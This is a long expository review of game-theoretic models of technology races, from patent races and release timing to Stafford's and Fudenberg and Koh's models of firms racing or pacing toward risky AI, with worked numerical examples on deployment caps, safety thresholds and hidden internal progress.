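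Evidence from roads is also mixed. The idea goes back to the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1975 evaluated American vehicle safety standards from the late 1960s. He reasoned that drivers in safer cars would trade some of the safety for more intense driving, and he found that the standards had no overall effect. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about HIV prevention, reports that later work proved his results wrong. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews studies of helmets and finds that they disagree. In one, helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed, while in another, men but not women rode faster when wearing one. A meta-analysis of injuries found that helmets benefited cyclists, with limited evidence of any negative effect. Cyclists are not usually competing against an enemy, so these studies are weak evidence of how strong the effect would be in an arms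 race.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that, in their model of two firms, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, but an equilibrium in which both firms slow down becomes possible when the risk is higher. Faster safety progress also favors slowing down, because a firm that stays within the safety threshold can then grow almost as quickly as one that races. Safety research could therefore weaken the reason for caution if it makes today's riskiest product a little less dangerous, or strengthen it if it speeds up the rise in what firms can do safely.

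Safety work could also do harm without making anyone bolder. According to *AI Safety* (2024), safety measures can increase expected harm if they postpone a failure until AI systems are more powerful and the failure does more damage. That cannot happen in Stafford and colleagues' game, because every disaster is equally bad whenever it occurs.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should keep working on safety, but that it may sometimes be better to hold back incremental results until they add up to a large reduction in risk. In other cases, researchers might do more good by improving a less powerful version, so that states choose it over a more dangerous one. This advice also has limits. With the odds in the worked example and an enmity of 0.10, tied actors wait for mastery and the risk is zero. If researchers halve the risk of partial deployment from 1% to 0.5%, waiting is no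 longer an equilibrium, so the actors start deploying version 1 and the overall risk rises to about 3%.

### What a cap would do

Stafford and colleagues did not test limits on deployment, so the results in this part are deduced from their model's rules, again using the worked example with a gap and an enmity of 0.9. Both actors obey each limit, which applies until someone masters the technology.

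| Rule | Overall disaster risk | Leader's expected payoff | Laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 41% | −0.51 | −0.84 |
| No one may deploy version 2 | 41% | −0.51 | −0.84 |
| Everyone must stay one level below their knowledge limit | 7% | −0.09 | −0.88 |
| No one may deploy anything | 0% | −0.22 | −0.68 |

A uniform ban on version 2, the most capable technology in the race, achieves nothing here because the leader was not using it anyway. The danger comes from the laggard's version 1, which is less capable and barely understood by the laggard. Extending the ban to version 3 would make things slightly worse, since an actor that had mastered the technology could no longer count on going first.

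The third rule, a safety margin, lets the leader deploy version 1 but forbids the laggard to deploy anything, because the laggard doesn't understand any of its versions well enough. The overall risk falls from 41% to about 7%, the same as when the laggard chooses to wait. The margin could stay in force after mastery without doing harm, since an actor at level 3 could use version 2 without risk and would still go ahead of a less knowledgeable rival.

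A uniform cap reduces risk much more when it forbids the versions that cause the risk. In the race with an enmity of 0.3 and a full-deployment risk of 15%, everyone deploys at the knowledge limit if there is no cap, and the overall risk is about 16%. A ban on version 2 reduces it to about 4% in the least risky equilibrium. The leader and tied actors lose their most dangerous option. The laggard then faces less pressure and a safer future, so it does better to wait too.

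The safety margin would be hard to negotiate because it leaves the laggard a little worse off than an unrestricted race. The leader gains far more than the laggard loses, so it could compensate the laggard and still benefit. Both sides would do better under a complete ban on deployment before mastery, which gives the laggard a fair chance to catch up. But such a ban would last about 75 periods on average, compared with about four for the unrestricted race, and the game's payoffs include no penalty for delay. The safety margin would need enforcing against the laggard, which gains by cheating, while the complete ban would need enforcing against the leader, which would gain by deploying version 1 even though the laggard would rather comply.

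A safety margin is also harder to check than a uniform cap, because the inspector must know what an actor could have deployed as well as what it has deployed.

Limiting risk instead of capability would avoid the need to define knowledge levels. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed such a limit for AI companies. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), outside assessors would cap the existential risk that each company may run, for example at 1% a month. In the worked example, a ceiling on the risk of each attempt, set anywhere from 1% to just under 11%, would have exactly the same effect as the safety margin. Both actors would face the same ceiling, but only the laggard would have to change its behavior. A ceiling has its own observation problem, because someone has to estimate the risk. Gan also shows that a regulator cannot guarantee both a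 strict ceiling and a limit on delay without knowing that safety research is productive enough.

Restraint by a single actor is much less effective than a rule that binds everyone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing AI laboratories and finds that when one adopts the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. In the worked example, if the leader stopped deploying in the gap and the laggard continued to gamble, the overall risk would rise from 41% to about 70%, because the leader's fairly safe attempts would no longer end the race early. If the laggard were certain that the leader would hold back for as long as the gap lasted, it would do better to wait as well, and the risk would be only about 3%. The leader would therefore benefit from promising to hold back, but it would also benefit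 from breaking that promise as soon as the laggard waited.

### How far the results extend

Stafford and colleagues varied several assumptions and found that both main results held. In one extension, a disaster harms only the actor that causes it. Actors then have no reason to deploy early just to prevent a rival's accident, but they still have a reason to take risks to win the prize. In another extension, even the third knowledge level is unsafe. A large gap is then more dangerous than a small gap or a tie if enmity and the power of the weaker version are both high, but safest if either is low.

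With three racers, one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity or the weaker version's power is relatively low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. Stafford and colleagues also suspect that additional racers make a close race more dangerous, since each has less hope of being first to master the technology.

The focus on the least risky equilibrium makes no difference in the worked example, because only one equilibrium of the kind Stafford and colleagues study exists at each of the two enmities, 0.5 and 0.9. A more important restriction may be the model's assumption that an actor's technical lead does not affect whether its rival can still win. Stafford and colleagues expect that if the laggard could end the race by giving up, corner-cutting would peak around the point where giving up became likely.

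If a laggard is about to gamble, other countries might help it catch up, or help the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues raise both possibilities but warn against reading too much into them. It may be better to reduce enmity through institutions that build trust, or to use rewards and penalties to discourage both sides from deploying a particularly risky technology. They see the model as a way to identify dangerous moments, when governments should consider every option.

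The worked example gives further reason for caution. Helping the laggard catch up would leave the risk almost unchanged at an enmity of 0.75 but cut it from 41% to 7% at 0.85, and no government can measure another's hostility that precisely. The kind of help also matters, because a laggard that receives knowledge can deploy the weaker version more safely, while one that receives only a more powerful weapon has a stronger reason to gamble. Stafford and colleagues make a related point about espionage and cyberattacks, which could spread knowledge whether or not anyone intends it. If secrets became impossible to keep, hostile rivals might end up level and behave more cautiously. Before then, though, some laggards that had been too weak to compete would become capable enough to be dangerous, and leaders would have reason to use their advantage before it disappeared.

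## Earlier economic models of research races and release dates

Economists studied random technical progress and release timing long before anyone added the risk of a shared disaster. They used models of patent races to study how hard rivals try when discoveries come at random, and models of adoption and release dates to study when a firm should stop waiting for something better. In both kinds of model, a firm's worst outcome was to spend its money and lose.

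### Races without memory

Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, described a race between identical firms that each make a single investment. The investment buys a random completion date, and the firm with the earliest date wins the prize. The size of the investment sets the firm's hazard rate, which then stays constant until someone wins. If two firms have hazard rates h₁ and h₂, the probability that firm 1 has won by time *t* is

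h₁/(h₁ + h₂) × (1 − e^(−(h₁ + h₂)t)).

The fraction is firm 1's share of the combined rate, and the expression in brackets is the probability that someone has finished. Suppose firm 1 has a rate of 0.3 a year and firm 2 a rate of 0.1. Firm 1 then wins 75% of races. The race has an 86% chance of ending within five years, so firm 1 has a 65% chance of winning by then. If no one has won after five years, the odds are still three to one in firm 1's favor, and the average remaining wait is still two and a half years.

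Lee and Wilde (1980) and Reinganum (1982) built further models with the same property, and Reinganum let firms plan spending that varies over time. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, points out that past research in these models has no effect on a firm's current chance of success. It therefore can't affect how hard the firm works now, and no firm is ever ahead or behind.

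### Races in stages

Some models make a firm's past progress matter by dividing the project into stages, all of which a firm must complete to win. A firm with one stage left is then ahead of a firm with two. If the work needed for each stage is certain, a small lead can decide the race. In models of this kind, including one by Fudenberg and colleagues (1983), a firm that is even slightly behind drops out at once to save money, because it can work out that it will lose.

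Harris and Vickers found in 1985 that a laggard quits immediately when firms take turns paying for steps toward a finish line. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, note that this does not happen in Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, where each step takes a random amount of time. The laggard stays in the race but works less hard than the leader. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern with two firms and two stages, and also found that both firms work harder if the laggard catches up.

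Part of the reason has nothing to do with rivalry, and a firm working alone is enough to show it. Suppose the prize is worth $1 billion and the interest rate is 10%. An effort of *u* gives a success rate of *u* per year and costs u²/2 billion dollars per year. With these costs, the firm's best effort equals the value of the next discovery in billions. If *V* is the value of the project with one stage left, the required return on the project must equal what it earns on average:

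0.1V = (1 − V)²/2, which gives V = 0.64.

With a prize of $0.64 billion for the first stage, the same equation gives the project a starting value of $0.37 billion. The first discovery adds $0.27 billion and the second adds $0.36 billion, so the firm works about a third harder on the second stage. Doraszelski calls this the *pure progress effect*.

In a race, this effect makes the leader work harder, so its lead tends to grow, a pattern economists call *increasing dominance*. Most of the competition happens in a short, intense period near the start, and the firm that wins then usually finishes the project with little further trouble.

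The laggard in these models has an option that the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' game lacks: it can save money by slowing down.

### When accumulated knowledge raises the chance of success

Dividing a project into stages only partly solves the problem of memory, because past work still counts for nothing within a stage. Doraszelski instead gave each firm a stock of knowledge, *z*, which grows with its effort, *u*, and fades at a rate δ as people leave or forget:

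change in z per unit of time = u − δz.

The success rates in the two kinds of race are

memoryless race: h = λu

Doraszelski's race: h = λu + γz^ψ.

Here λ measures how much current effort helps and γ how much accumulated knowledge helps. Additional knowledge brings diminishing returns if the exponent ψ is below 1, constant returns if it equals 1, and increasing returns if it is above 1. Setting γ to zero turns the second formula into the first.

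The table shows the difference when λ, γ and ψ all equal 1, the leader has a knowledge stock of 0.6 and the laggard has 0.1. It gives the probability that the laggard wins if the discovery comes at this moment.

| Current effort | Memoryless race | Doraszelski's race |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms 0.2 | 50% | 27% |
| Leader 0.2, laggard 0.4 | 67% | 38% |
| Leader 0, laggard 0.4 | 100% | 45% |

A firm that stops working in the memoryless race has no chance, but in Doraszelski's race its earlier work may still lead to success. The leader therefore remains the favorite for the moment even if it stops, which gives it a reason to work less. Doraszelski calls this the *pure knowledge effect*. The laggard has less past work to rely on, so it works harder.

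He had to solve the model numerically, which he did for 1,458 combinations of parameters, half with ψ = 1 and half with ψ = 2. When ψ was 1, the laggard always spent more than the leader, apart from a few cases that he attributed to numerical errors. The extra effort did not make up for a poor start. In one simulation, the leader began with one and a half times the stock that firms approach in the long run, while the laggard began with nothing. The laggard outspent the leader throughout but won only about 28% of races overall, and about 14% of those that ended almost immediately.

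With increasing returns (ψ = 2), a small stock of knowledge is of little use, so a laggard that has only just started may spend less than the leader at first and then outspend it once its own stock is large enough. The laggard outspent the leader at every point in only 13% of these cases. The gap in knowledge still closed steadily in 68% of them, partly because a firm with more knowledge loses more of it through forgetting.

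The exponent also affects whether firms spend the most in close races. For a given amount of combined knowledge, two firms with constant returns spend the most in total when one knows more than the other. With increasing returns, in 74% of cases they spend the most when their knowledge is equal. Spending is not recklessness, so these results do not directly support or contradict what Stafford and colleagues found about gaps and ties. But they show that the answer to a similar question can depend on one feature of how knowledge works, which is hard to observe in a real laboratory.

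Doraszelski's result depends on adding current effort and past knowledge together. He acknowledges that if the two were multiplied, knowledge would be useless without continued work, and the leader would have more reason to keep working. Laggards would then try less hard to catch up, and the pattern might give way to increasing dominance. His example of the human genome fits the model only in part. The leader in his simulations eases off, but the established Human Genome Project responded to the entry of an underdog, the company Celera Genomics, in 1998 by greatly speeding up its work and moving its target date from 2005 to 2003.

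A knowledge stock z can also represent experiments in progress, such as bacterial cultures that are still growing. Each experiment then produces a result at rate δ, and a fraction γ/δ of results are successes, so successes arrive at rate γz. Even if no new experiments were started, those in progress could still produce a discovery. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) study firms in a similar race, where technologies produce results only after a delay. They mention the New Horizons space probe, which left Earth in 2006 and passed Pluto in 2015.

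Spending also depends on how much the loser receives. If the loser receives nothing, each firm spends more than would be best for the two together, because part of its gain comes at its rival's expense. If the loser can copy the discovery immediately and for free, each firm spends too little, hoping the other will do the work. Doraszelski calls the first case a preemption game and the second a waiting game.

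### When to stop improving

In the race models so far, a firm that makes the final discovery wins automatically. Models of adoption and release dates add a decision about timing. *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption* (Farzin, Huisman and Kort, 1998) studies a firm that does not know how soon better technologies will arrive or how much better they will be. The firm cannot reverse its choice, so adopting today's version means giving up the chance to choose a better one later.

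A firm that improves its own product faces much the same choice. Suppose it can release the product only once, and the product would be worth *x* if released now. Improvements arrive at random at an average rate of ρ per year, and each adds *g* to the product's value on average. The firm discounts future income at rate *r*. A rival releases its own product at hazard rate *h*, and the firm gets nothing if the rival releases first.

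Now compare releasing the product today with waiting for a very short time, *dt*. Waiting brings an expected improvement of ρg·dt. It costs rx·dt because the income arrives later, and hx·dt because the rival might move first. The firm should therefore wait as long as

ρg > rx + hx,

and release the product once *x* reaches ρg/(r + h).

For example, suppose the discount rate is 10% and an improvement that adds $10 million arrives every two years on average, so ρg is $5 million a year.

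| Situation | Annual cost of waiting | Release when the product is worth |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.10x | $50 million |
| A rival moves at a rate of 15% a year, and the loser gets nothing | 0.25x | $20 million |
| The same rival, but coming second is worth half as much as coming first | 0.175x | $29 million |
| The same rival, the loser gets nothing, and research costs $1 million a year | 0.25x + $1 million | $16 million |

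If every improvement is worth exactly $10 million, a firm that starts from nothing and has no rival waits for five improvements, which takes ten years on average. With the rival in the second row, it plans to wait for only two, or about four years. The rival shortens the planned wait only by increasing the expected loss from each year of delay.

The firm only needs to compare releasing now with waiting a moment longer, because the product's value never falls. Once waiting stops being worthwhile, it will not become worthwhile again. This comparison would not be enough if the firm expected improvements to come faster or get larger, since it might then wait through a poor year to reach better ones. The same is true if the rival might soon drop out.

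Farzin and colleagues considered a competitive firm, one too small to influence its market, so their problem belongs in the first row. Most models of this kind assume that new technologies arrive at a constant rate. Under that assumption, a firm that passes up a technology when it appears has no reason to adopt it a year later, because nothing has changed. In *Optimal technology adoption when the arrival rate of new technologies changes*, Hagspiel, Huisman and Nunes (2015) allowed the rate to change if nothing new arrives for some time. They found that firms often adopt a technology well after its introduction, as real firms do. In the example, a firm with no rival and a product worth $30 million would wait at first. If the rate of improvement then fell by half, its threshold would fall from $50 million to $25 million, and it would release the same product it had been holding back.

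The third row is closer to the market in Dutta, Lach and Rustichini's *Better Late than Early* (1995). The paper models two firms after an initial breakthrough, when a new product is still improving and each firm has one chance to bring its version to market. When the firms choose to enter determines the quality of each product and the difference between them. The second firm to enter such a market does not necessarily lose, because some customers will pay more for a better product. If an early rival took only a tenth of the value of the firm's product, the firm in the example would wait until its product was worth about $43 million, instead of $20 million.

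### Releasing early for fear of being scooped

The rule above treats the rival's hazard rate as given, but the rival is making the same calculation, often in secret. Charles Darwin was in this position in the 1850s. He wanted to publish a complete account of natural selection, but a paper by Alfred Russel Wallace that he learned of in 1856 made him worry about losing priority. When a parcel from Wallace arrived in 1858, Darwin saw that he had a competitor with the same idea and settled for a short sketch. The Linnean Society heard papers by both men that July.

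*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) models two researchers who each have a breakthrough at a random time and keep it secret. The idea is worth nothing at first and becomes more valuable with work, up to a point. Whoever publishes first gets the credit, and the other gets nothing. Neither researcher knows whether the other has had a breakthrough until the other publishes.

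If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate λ, then in the only equilibrium both researchers let every idea mature for the same length of time. Each therefore expects the other to publish at rate λ once ideas have had time to mature. The best time to publish is when the idea's discounted value is growing at rate λ. This is the earlier rule in percentage terms, with *h* = λ, which is to wait while the product's value is growing faster than *r* + *h*.

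Suppose an idea's value is proportional to the time spent on it, *m*, and the discount rate is 10% a year. The value then grows at a rate of 1/m, so the researcher should publish when

1/m = 0.10 + λ.

With no competitor, the researcher works on the idea for ten years. If the other researcher has breakthroughs at a rate of 0.4 a year, both publish after two years, when the idea is worth a fifth as much. If each knew that the other had just had the same idea, neither would let it mature at all. Researchers therefore wait longer when they don't know their rival's position. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* similarly reports that private information reduces the waste from rushing when competitors enter at secret times.

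Being better at making breakthroughs can therefore make the results worse. If breakthroughs become more frequent over time, researchers have more reason to fear being scooped, so they publish less mature work. Bobtcheff and colleagues warn against reading a rise in patenting as higher productivity, since it may only reflect a more intense race. Better tools for developing an idea lead to more mature work because they raise the reward for waiting.

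When researchers differ in ability, the more capable one waits longer before release. A researcher who has breakthroughs more often than a competitor is less likely to be beaten, and one who is better at developing ideas gains more from each extra month. The model therefore predicts that faster researchers within a race produce better work, even though making everyone faster lowers quality. Economists have since looked for such effects in the records of real scientific competitions.

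### Random improvements that only their owner can see

In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, ideas arrive at random times but then improve predictably. Hopenhayn and Squintani made the improvement random. In their model, two firms develop an innovation through discoveries that arrive at a constant rate and vary in size. Each firm knows the value of its own innovation but not the rival's, and the race ends when either firm files for a patent.

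Each firm becomes willing to patent a less valuable innovation as time passes. Early on, its rival has probably discovered very little and is unlikely to file soon. Later, a rival that has not filed may have accumulated several discoveries and be close to filing. Each firm also knows that the other is lowering its standard, which further increases the risk that the rival will file first.

Their equations can be applied to the earlier example. Suppose improvements still arrive every two years on average, but their sizes follow an exponential distribution with an average of $10 million, and the loser gets nothing. At the start, each firm would file only if its innovation were worth about $48 million, almost the same as with no rival. As the race goes on, the threshold falls toward about $8 million. By then each firm expects the other to file as soon as it discovers anything more, so the rival's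 hazard rate is the full discovery rate of 0.5:

x = 5/(0.1 + 0.5) = 8.3.

If the firms could see each other's progress, they would be impatient from the beginning. Under Hopenhayn and Squintani's conditions, the public race would end no later than when the two innovations' combined value reached about $17 million. Neither firm could safely wait for more, because the other would anticipate its filing and file first. A firm that expected this would file even earlier. Secrecy weakens this pressure to file early, so the race is expected to last longer when progress is private.

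The delay is good for the firms in this example, because they would wait even longer if they pooled their information and maximized their joint profit. Whether it is good for everyone else depends on how much the public loses from late disclosure.

Stronger patents can also delay disclosure. A patent that captures more of an innovation's value makes filing today more profitable, but it also makes the next improvement more valuable. Hopenhayn and Squintani found that the second effect is larger when research is expensive compared with developing the finished innovation. Firms have a reason to file early because continuing research costs money, but that cost matters less when the patent is worth more.

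### What the risky race keeps and what it leaves out

Stafford and colleagues keep the random arrival of discoveries and the advantage of being first from earlier models of research races. Their knowledge levels resemble the stages in Harris and Vickers's model, but time already spent at a level does not affect the chance of reaching the next. Models of arms races were less useful as a starting point because most do not track how arms accumulate. Stafford and colleagues mention Fearon (2011) as an exception, though in that model arms accumulate without randomness.

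The model of deployment under random technical progress leaves out the choice of effort and the cost of research, which were central to patent-race theory. It also leaves out private progress, since each actor sees the other's knowledge level. Hopenhayn and Squintani's results suggest that this could make the actors deploy too quickly, although a secret rival might also be dangerous in a risky race. An actor can also deploy more than once, while a firm in the release models gets only one chance.

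The game also differs in having no discount rate, so delay harms an actor only if its rival acts or learns in the meantime. With no discount rate and no research cost, the threshold in the late stage of Hopenhayn and Squintani's race becomes ρg/ρ = *g*, the average size of an improvement. The discovery rate ρ cancels out because faster discovery brings both a better version and the rival's next move sooner. The same cancellation occurs in the condition for tied actors to wait.

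The largest change from the release models is that waiting in the risky race makes the product safer as well as more valuable. The risky race also gives an actor more to fear from its rival. A firm in a patent race fears only that its rival will succeed, and the social waste comes largely from research spending by firms that win nothing. In the risky race, an actor must also fear its rival's accidents. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also adds a shared danger to the older kind of race, but the danger comes from development itself, so if both sides stop, a firm can keep its existing product and avoid further danger.

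## Models in which rivals can stop or slow down

In most patent-race models and in Stafford and colleagues' game, each side learns something new at random times. In several papers from 2025 and 2026, rivals instead advance steadily for as long as they choose to, and the question is how far they go. These models still include chance. In two papers by Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster happens at a random time, and in a paper by David Tan, the value of the prize rises and falls at random.

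In these models, the timing of discoveries is predictable, and a leader stays ahead as long as it keeps moving at full speed. A rival's response after one side holds back matters much more than when discoveries arrive.

### How far rivals go when stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that start with the same technology and advance at the same fixed speed. Each can stop at any time but can never restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both firms have stopped, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at hazard rate λ. It is as if disaster strikes when technology crosses an unknown threshold, so any level the firms have already reached without a disaster is safe.

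Only the more advanced firm's technology affects the hazard, so a laggard can't cause a disaster. In Stafford and colleagues' game, by contrast, the laggard's gamble was often the main danger. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that their results could change if the second firm's technology mattered almost as much as the first's. A firm that stopped would then make the race safer for its rival, which might race for longer.

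To see where the firms stop, take a firm that is level with a rival that has just stopped. If the firm stops too, it earns its current profit π for ever, which is worth π/r at a discount rate of *r*. If it goes on alone for a short time *dt*, its profit rises by a proportion a·dt, but with probability λ·dt it loses everything. The value of its future profits becomes

(π/r)(1 + a·dt)(1 − λ·dt) ≈ (π/r)[1 + (a − λ)dt].

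So the firm should keep advancing while *a*, the proportional gain from advancing, is greater than the hazard rate λ, and stop when the two are equal. The discount rate does not affect this comparison because the firm collects its current profit in the meantime whether it advances or not.

In any equilibrium, the technology goes no further than this point, provided that each firm sees at once when the other stops. A firm at this point knows that if it stops, its rival will stop too because it no longer has a competitor. Either firm can therefore end the race, and both would lose by letting it continue. Before this point, if one firm stopped, its rival would continue.

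The last firm still moving also gets at least as far as a monopolist would before stopping. Fudenberg and Koh use "monopolist" to mean a firm whose rival never makes any progress. They assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, so the last firm has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

One of their examples has two firms dividing a market according to how advanced they are. Taking a year as the unit of time, each year of progress raises the value of a firm's product by 30%, and a firm that is level with its rival gains another 50% by taking market share. The hazard rate starts at 20% a year and grows by 40% a year. The ceiling is where

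0.2e^(0.4t) = 0.3 + 0.5, which gives t = 3.5 years.

A monopolist gains less and less market share as its share approaches 100%, so it stops earlier. Two firms that could agree on a common limit would stop even earlier, because neither can take market share from the other if they advance together, and so only the 30% counts. The chances of disaster in the table follow from the same hazard rate.

| Where development stops | Time | Chance of a disaster by then |
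|---|---|---|
| At the best common limit for the two firms | 1.0 years | 22% |
| At the floor | 1.9 years | 44% |
| At the ceiling | 3.5 years | 78% |

The best common limit is not an equilibrium, because if both firms planned to stop after one year, either could do better by waiting until the other has stopped for good and then continuing alone for a while. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for moderate competition like this, both firms stop together at the ceiling. When competition for market share is fiercer, one firm stops before the other, and both stop below the ceiling.

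These results depend on the assumption that a firm that stops cannot restart. If it could, the threat of restarting might keep both firms at an early limit, but such threats could also sustain a race past the ceiling.

They also depend on the danger ending when development ends. If a technology stays dangerous for as long as it exists, stopping doesn't remove the risk that firms have already created. All a firm can avoid is the additional risk from going further. Fudenberg and Koh show that it then stops only when

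a ≤ λ′/(r + λ),

where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is growing. With a 10% discount rate and the hazard above, the right side is always below 0.4. Firms that are level gain 0.8 by advancing, so the ceiling disappears. Raising the hazard uniformly makes things worse, because firms with a short expected future have less to protect. It is an open question which version fits AI better, since a model that behaved safely in its first month might still fail in its tenth.

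### Rivals that notice late or never stop

Suppose now that one firm stops, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. The rival keeps advancing in the meantime, so the firm that stopped has a shrinking market and faces the same danger as before.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant hazard rate of 1 a year, so a race lasts a year on average before disaster. Advancing raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50% a year and reduces its rival's at 25% a year, and the discount rate is 10%. Since 50% is well below the hazard rate, both firms would stop at once if each could see the other's actions. Their formulas give the following values.

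| What happens | Value to the firm, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both stop at once | 10.0 |
| The firm stops, and its rival notices and stops after a year on average | 4.7 |
| Both race until there is a disaster | 1.2 |
| The firm stops, and its rival never notices | 0.7 |

Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if the average delay is longer than 15 years. In a less dangerous race, with a hazard rate of 0.6, the threshold is 7 years. Greater danger makes firms more willing to stop first because they have more to gain if the rival eventually follows.

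If a rival will never notice that a firm has stopped, stopping is worse for the firm than racing, however high the hazard rate is. The rival keeps advancing the technology, so the danger stays the same and the firm that stopped earns less. The last row of the table is one example.

When the delay is well below the limit, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium, but neither firm wants to stop first. Each would rather keep its advantage until it has seen the other give up. The firms can therefore go past the ceiling, though not far if each quickly learns what the other has done. Under some further conditions, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

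Distrust is harder to overcome. Fudenberg and Koh model this distrust by adding a chance that a rival will never stop, whatever happens. The same numbers and an average delay of two years give three cases.

- If each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race until disaster.
- Between about 9% and 17%, rational firms may all stop at once or may all race, depending on what they expect of each other.
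- Above about 17%, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems likely enough to hold out. At 50%, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4%.

These percentages are low because racing is almost suicidal in the example. With a hazard rate of 0.6, the middle case disappears and firms need to believe there is more than about a 38% chance that their rival is rational.

Faster news can even undo an agreement to stop. If each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, there is an equilibrium in which both stop together when news is delayed by three years on average. That equilibrium disappears when the average delay is one year, because each firm would rather race a little longer and check that the other has really stopped. Stopping becomes possible again when the delay is below about seven months, because a firm that stops first can count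 on a quick response from a rational rival.

### Slowing down while safety catches up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each of two firms chooses how fast to advance its capability, from zero to full speed, and can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger while the leader's capability is at or below the threshold, but above it there is a risk of a catastrophe that ends both firms' profits. Racing means going at full speed, and pacing means advancing with the threshold.

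Fudenberg and Koh let a firm's profit grow at rate α when it advances at full speed and shrink at rate β when its rival does, with α greater than β. If both firms pace, their profits grow at g(α − β). If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a constant hazard rate of λ above the threshold, firms that start level at the threshold can expect, per unit of current profit,

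both pacing: 1/[r − g(α − β)]

both racing: 1/[r + λ − (α − β)].

Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when the second denominator is no smaller than the first, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the extra growth in profits that the firms give up by pacing. If the hazard rate is lower than that, even two firms that trusted each other completely would rather race.

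A second cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies when a rival races whatever happens. A leader that slows to the pace of safety gives up growth of (1 − g)α, without the gain of (1 − g)β it would get if its rival also slowed down. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only at a higher hazard rate.

Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2 in one example. If the unit of time is ten years, a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. The discount rate is 30% a year, and safety advances by half a year's worth of capability each year. The cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year.

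| Hazard rate above the threshold | Value of both racing, in years of current profit | Value of both pacing | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.3 | 4.0 | Racing only |
| 8% a year | 3.6 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% a year | 3.1 | 4.0 | Pacing only |

At 12%, always racing is not an equilibrium strategy because a firm that is ahead at the threshold would do better to slow down, even if its rival never did. Only a leader can reduce the danger this way, because if a firm that is level with a racing rival slows down, the rival then sets the pace.

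In the middle region, expectations decide the outcome, as they sometimes do in Stafford and colleagues' game. Fudenberg and Koh show this with an example in which the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold and is equivalent to about 9% a year. The leader is at the threshold, one year of full-speed development ahead of the laggard, and can pace for two years while the laggard catches up. Pacing is worth 3.70 years of profit to the leader if the laggard then paces too, but 3.40 if the laggard keeps racing. Racing from the start is worth 3.45, so the leader will pace if it expects the laggard to join it, and otherwise race.

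Even in the pacing equilibrium, the laggard races until it catches up. This is harmless because only the leader's capability creates risk, so the leader can wait for the laggard. Pacing would be much less safe if the laggard's less mature technology were also dangerous, as Stafford and colleagues assume.

Pacing also has to start before capability is too far above the threshold. Capability above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause, so waiting for safety to catch up prolongs the risk as well as reducing growth. With a hazard rate of 8%, two level firms will pause if safety will catch up within about a year, and otherwise prefer to race. At 12%, they will pause for up to 1.9 years.

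If safety advanced at 90% of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 2% a year. How much pacing would slow AI down in practice is a separate question. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan estimates that a common rule would lengthen a race between three laboratories from 18 months to 69 in an illustrative calibration.

These equilibria use Markov strategies, which do not depend on past conduct. Firms could instead punish a violation, for example by pacing until someone races and then racing forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this does not change the condition for permanent pacing from a level start. Permanent pacing must still be worth at least as much as joint racing, because the threat of joint racing does not deter a firm that prefers it.

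### Progress that a rival cannot see

A firm that appears to slow down might continue at full speed in private. AI companies often have internal systems that are more capable than the ones they sell, and Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to cover this. In the extended model, a new capability stays inside the firm for a fixed period, the deployment lag. During that time the rival can't see it, and it brings neither profit nor danger.

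A firm that secretly starts racing can therefore race for the whole lag before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it never catches up because both firms have the same top speed. The cheater keeps its extra market share until there is a disaster. A longer lag creates a bigger lead and a stronger temptation to cheat.

With the numbers used above and a constant hazard rate, the longest lag at which pacing can survive works out as follows.

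| Hazard rate above the threshold | Longest deployment lag |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Pacing is impossible at any lag |
| 6% a year | 0.9 years |
| 8% a year | 3.5 years |
| 9% a year | 6.1 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any lag |

At 8%, a firm that cheated with a lag of 3.5 years would end up about 1.7 years of development ahead, just enough to offset the danger. At 10% or more, no lead is worth the risk. Even then, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so the table shows only when pacing is possible.

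Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance to outside evaluators who work inside the company. Such disclosure shortens the time that cheating can go unnoticed. Their extension leaves out accidents with models that only the developer uses, which is a significant omission if companies use their most capable models internally for months.

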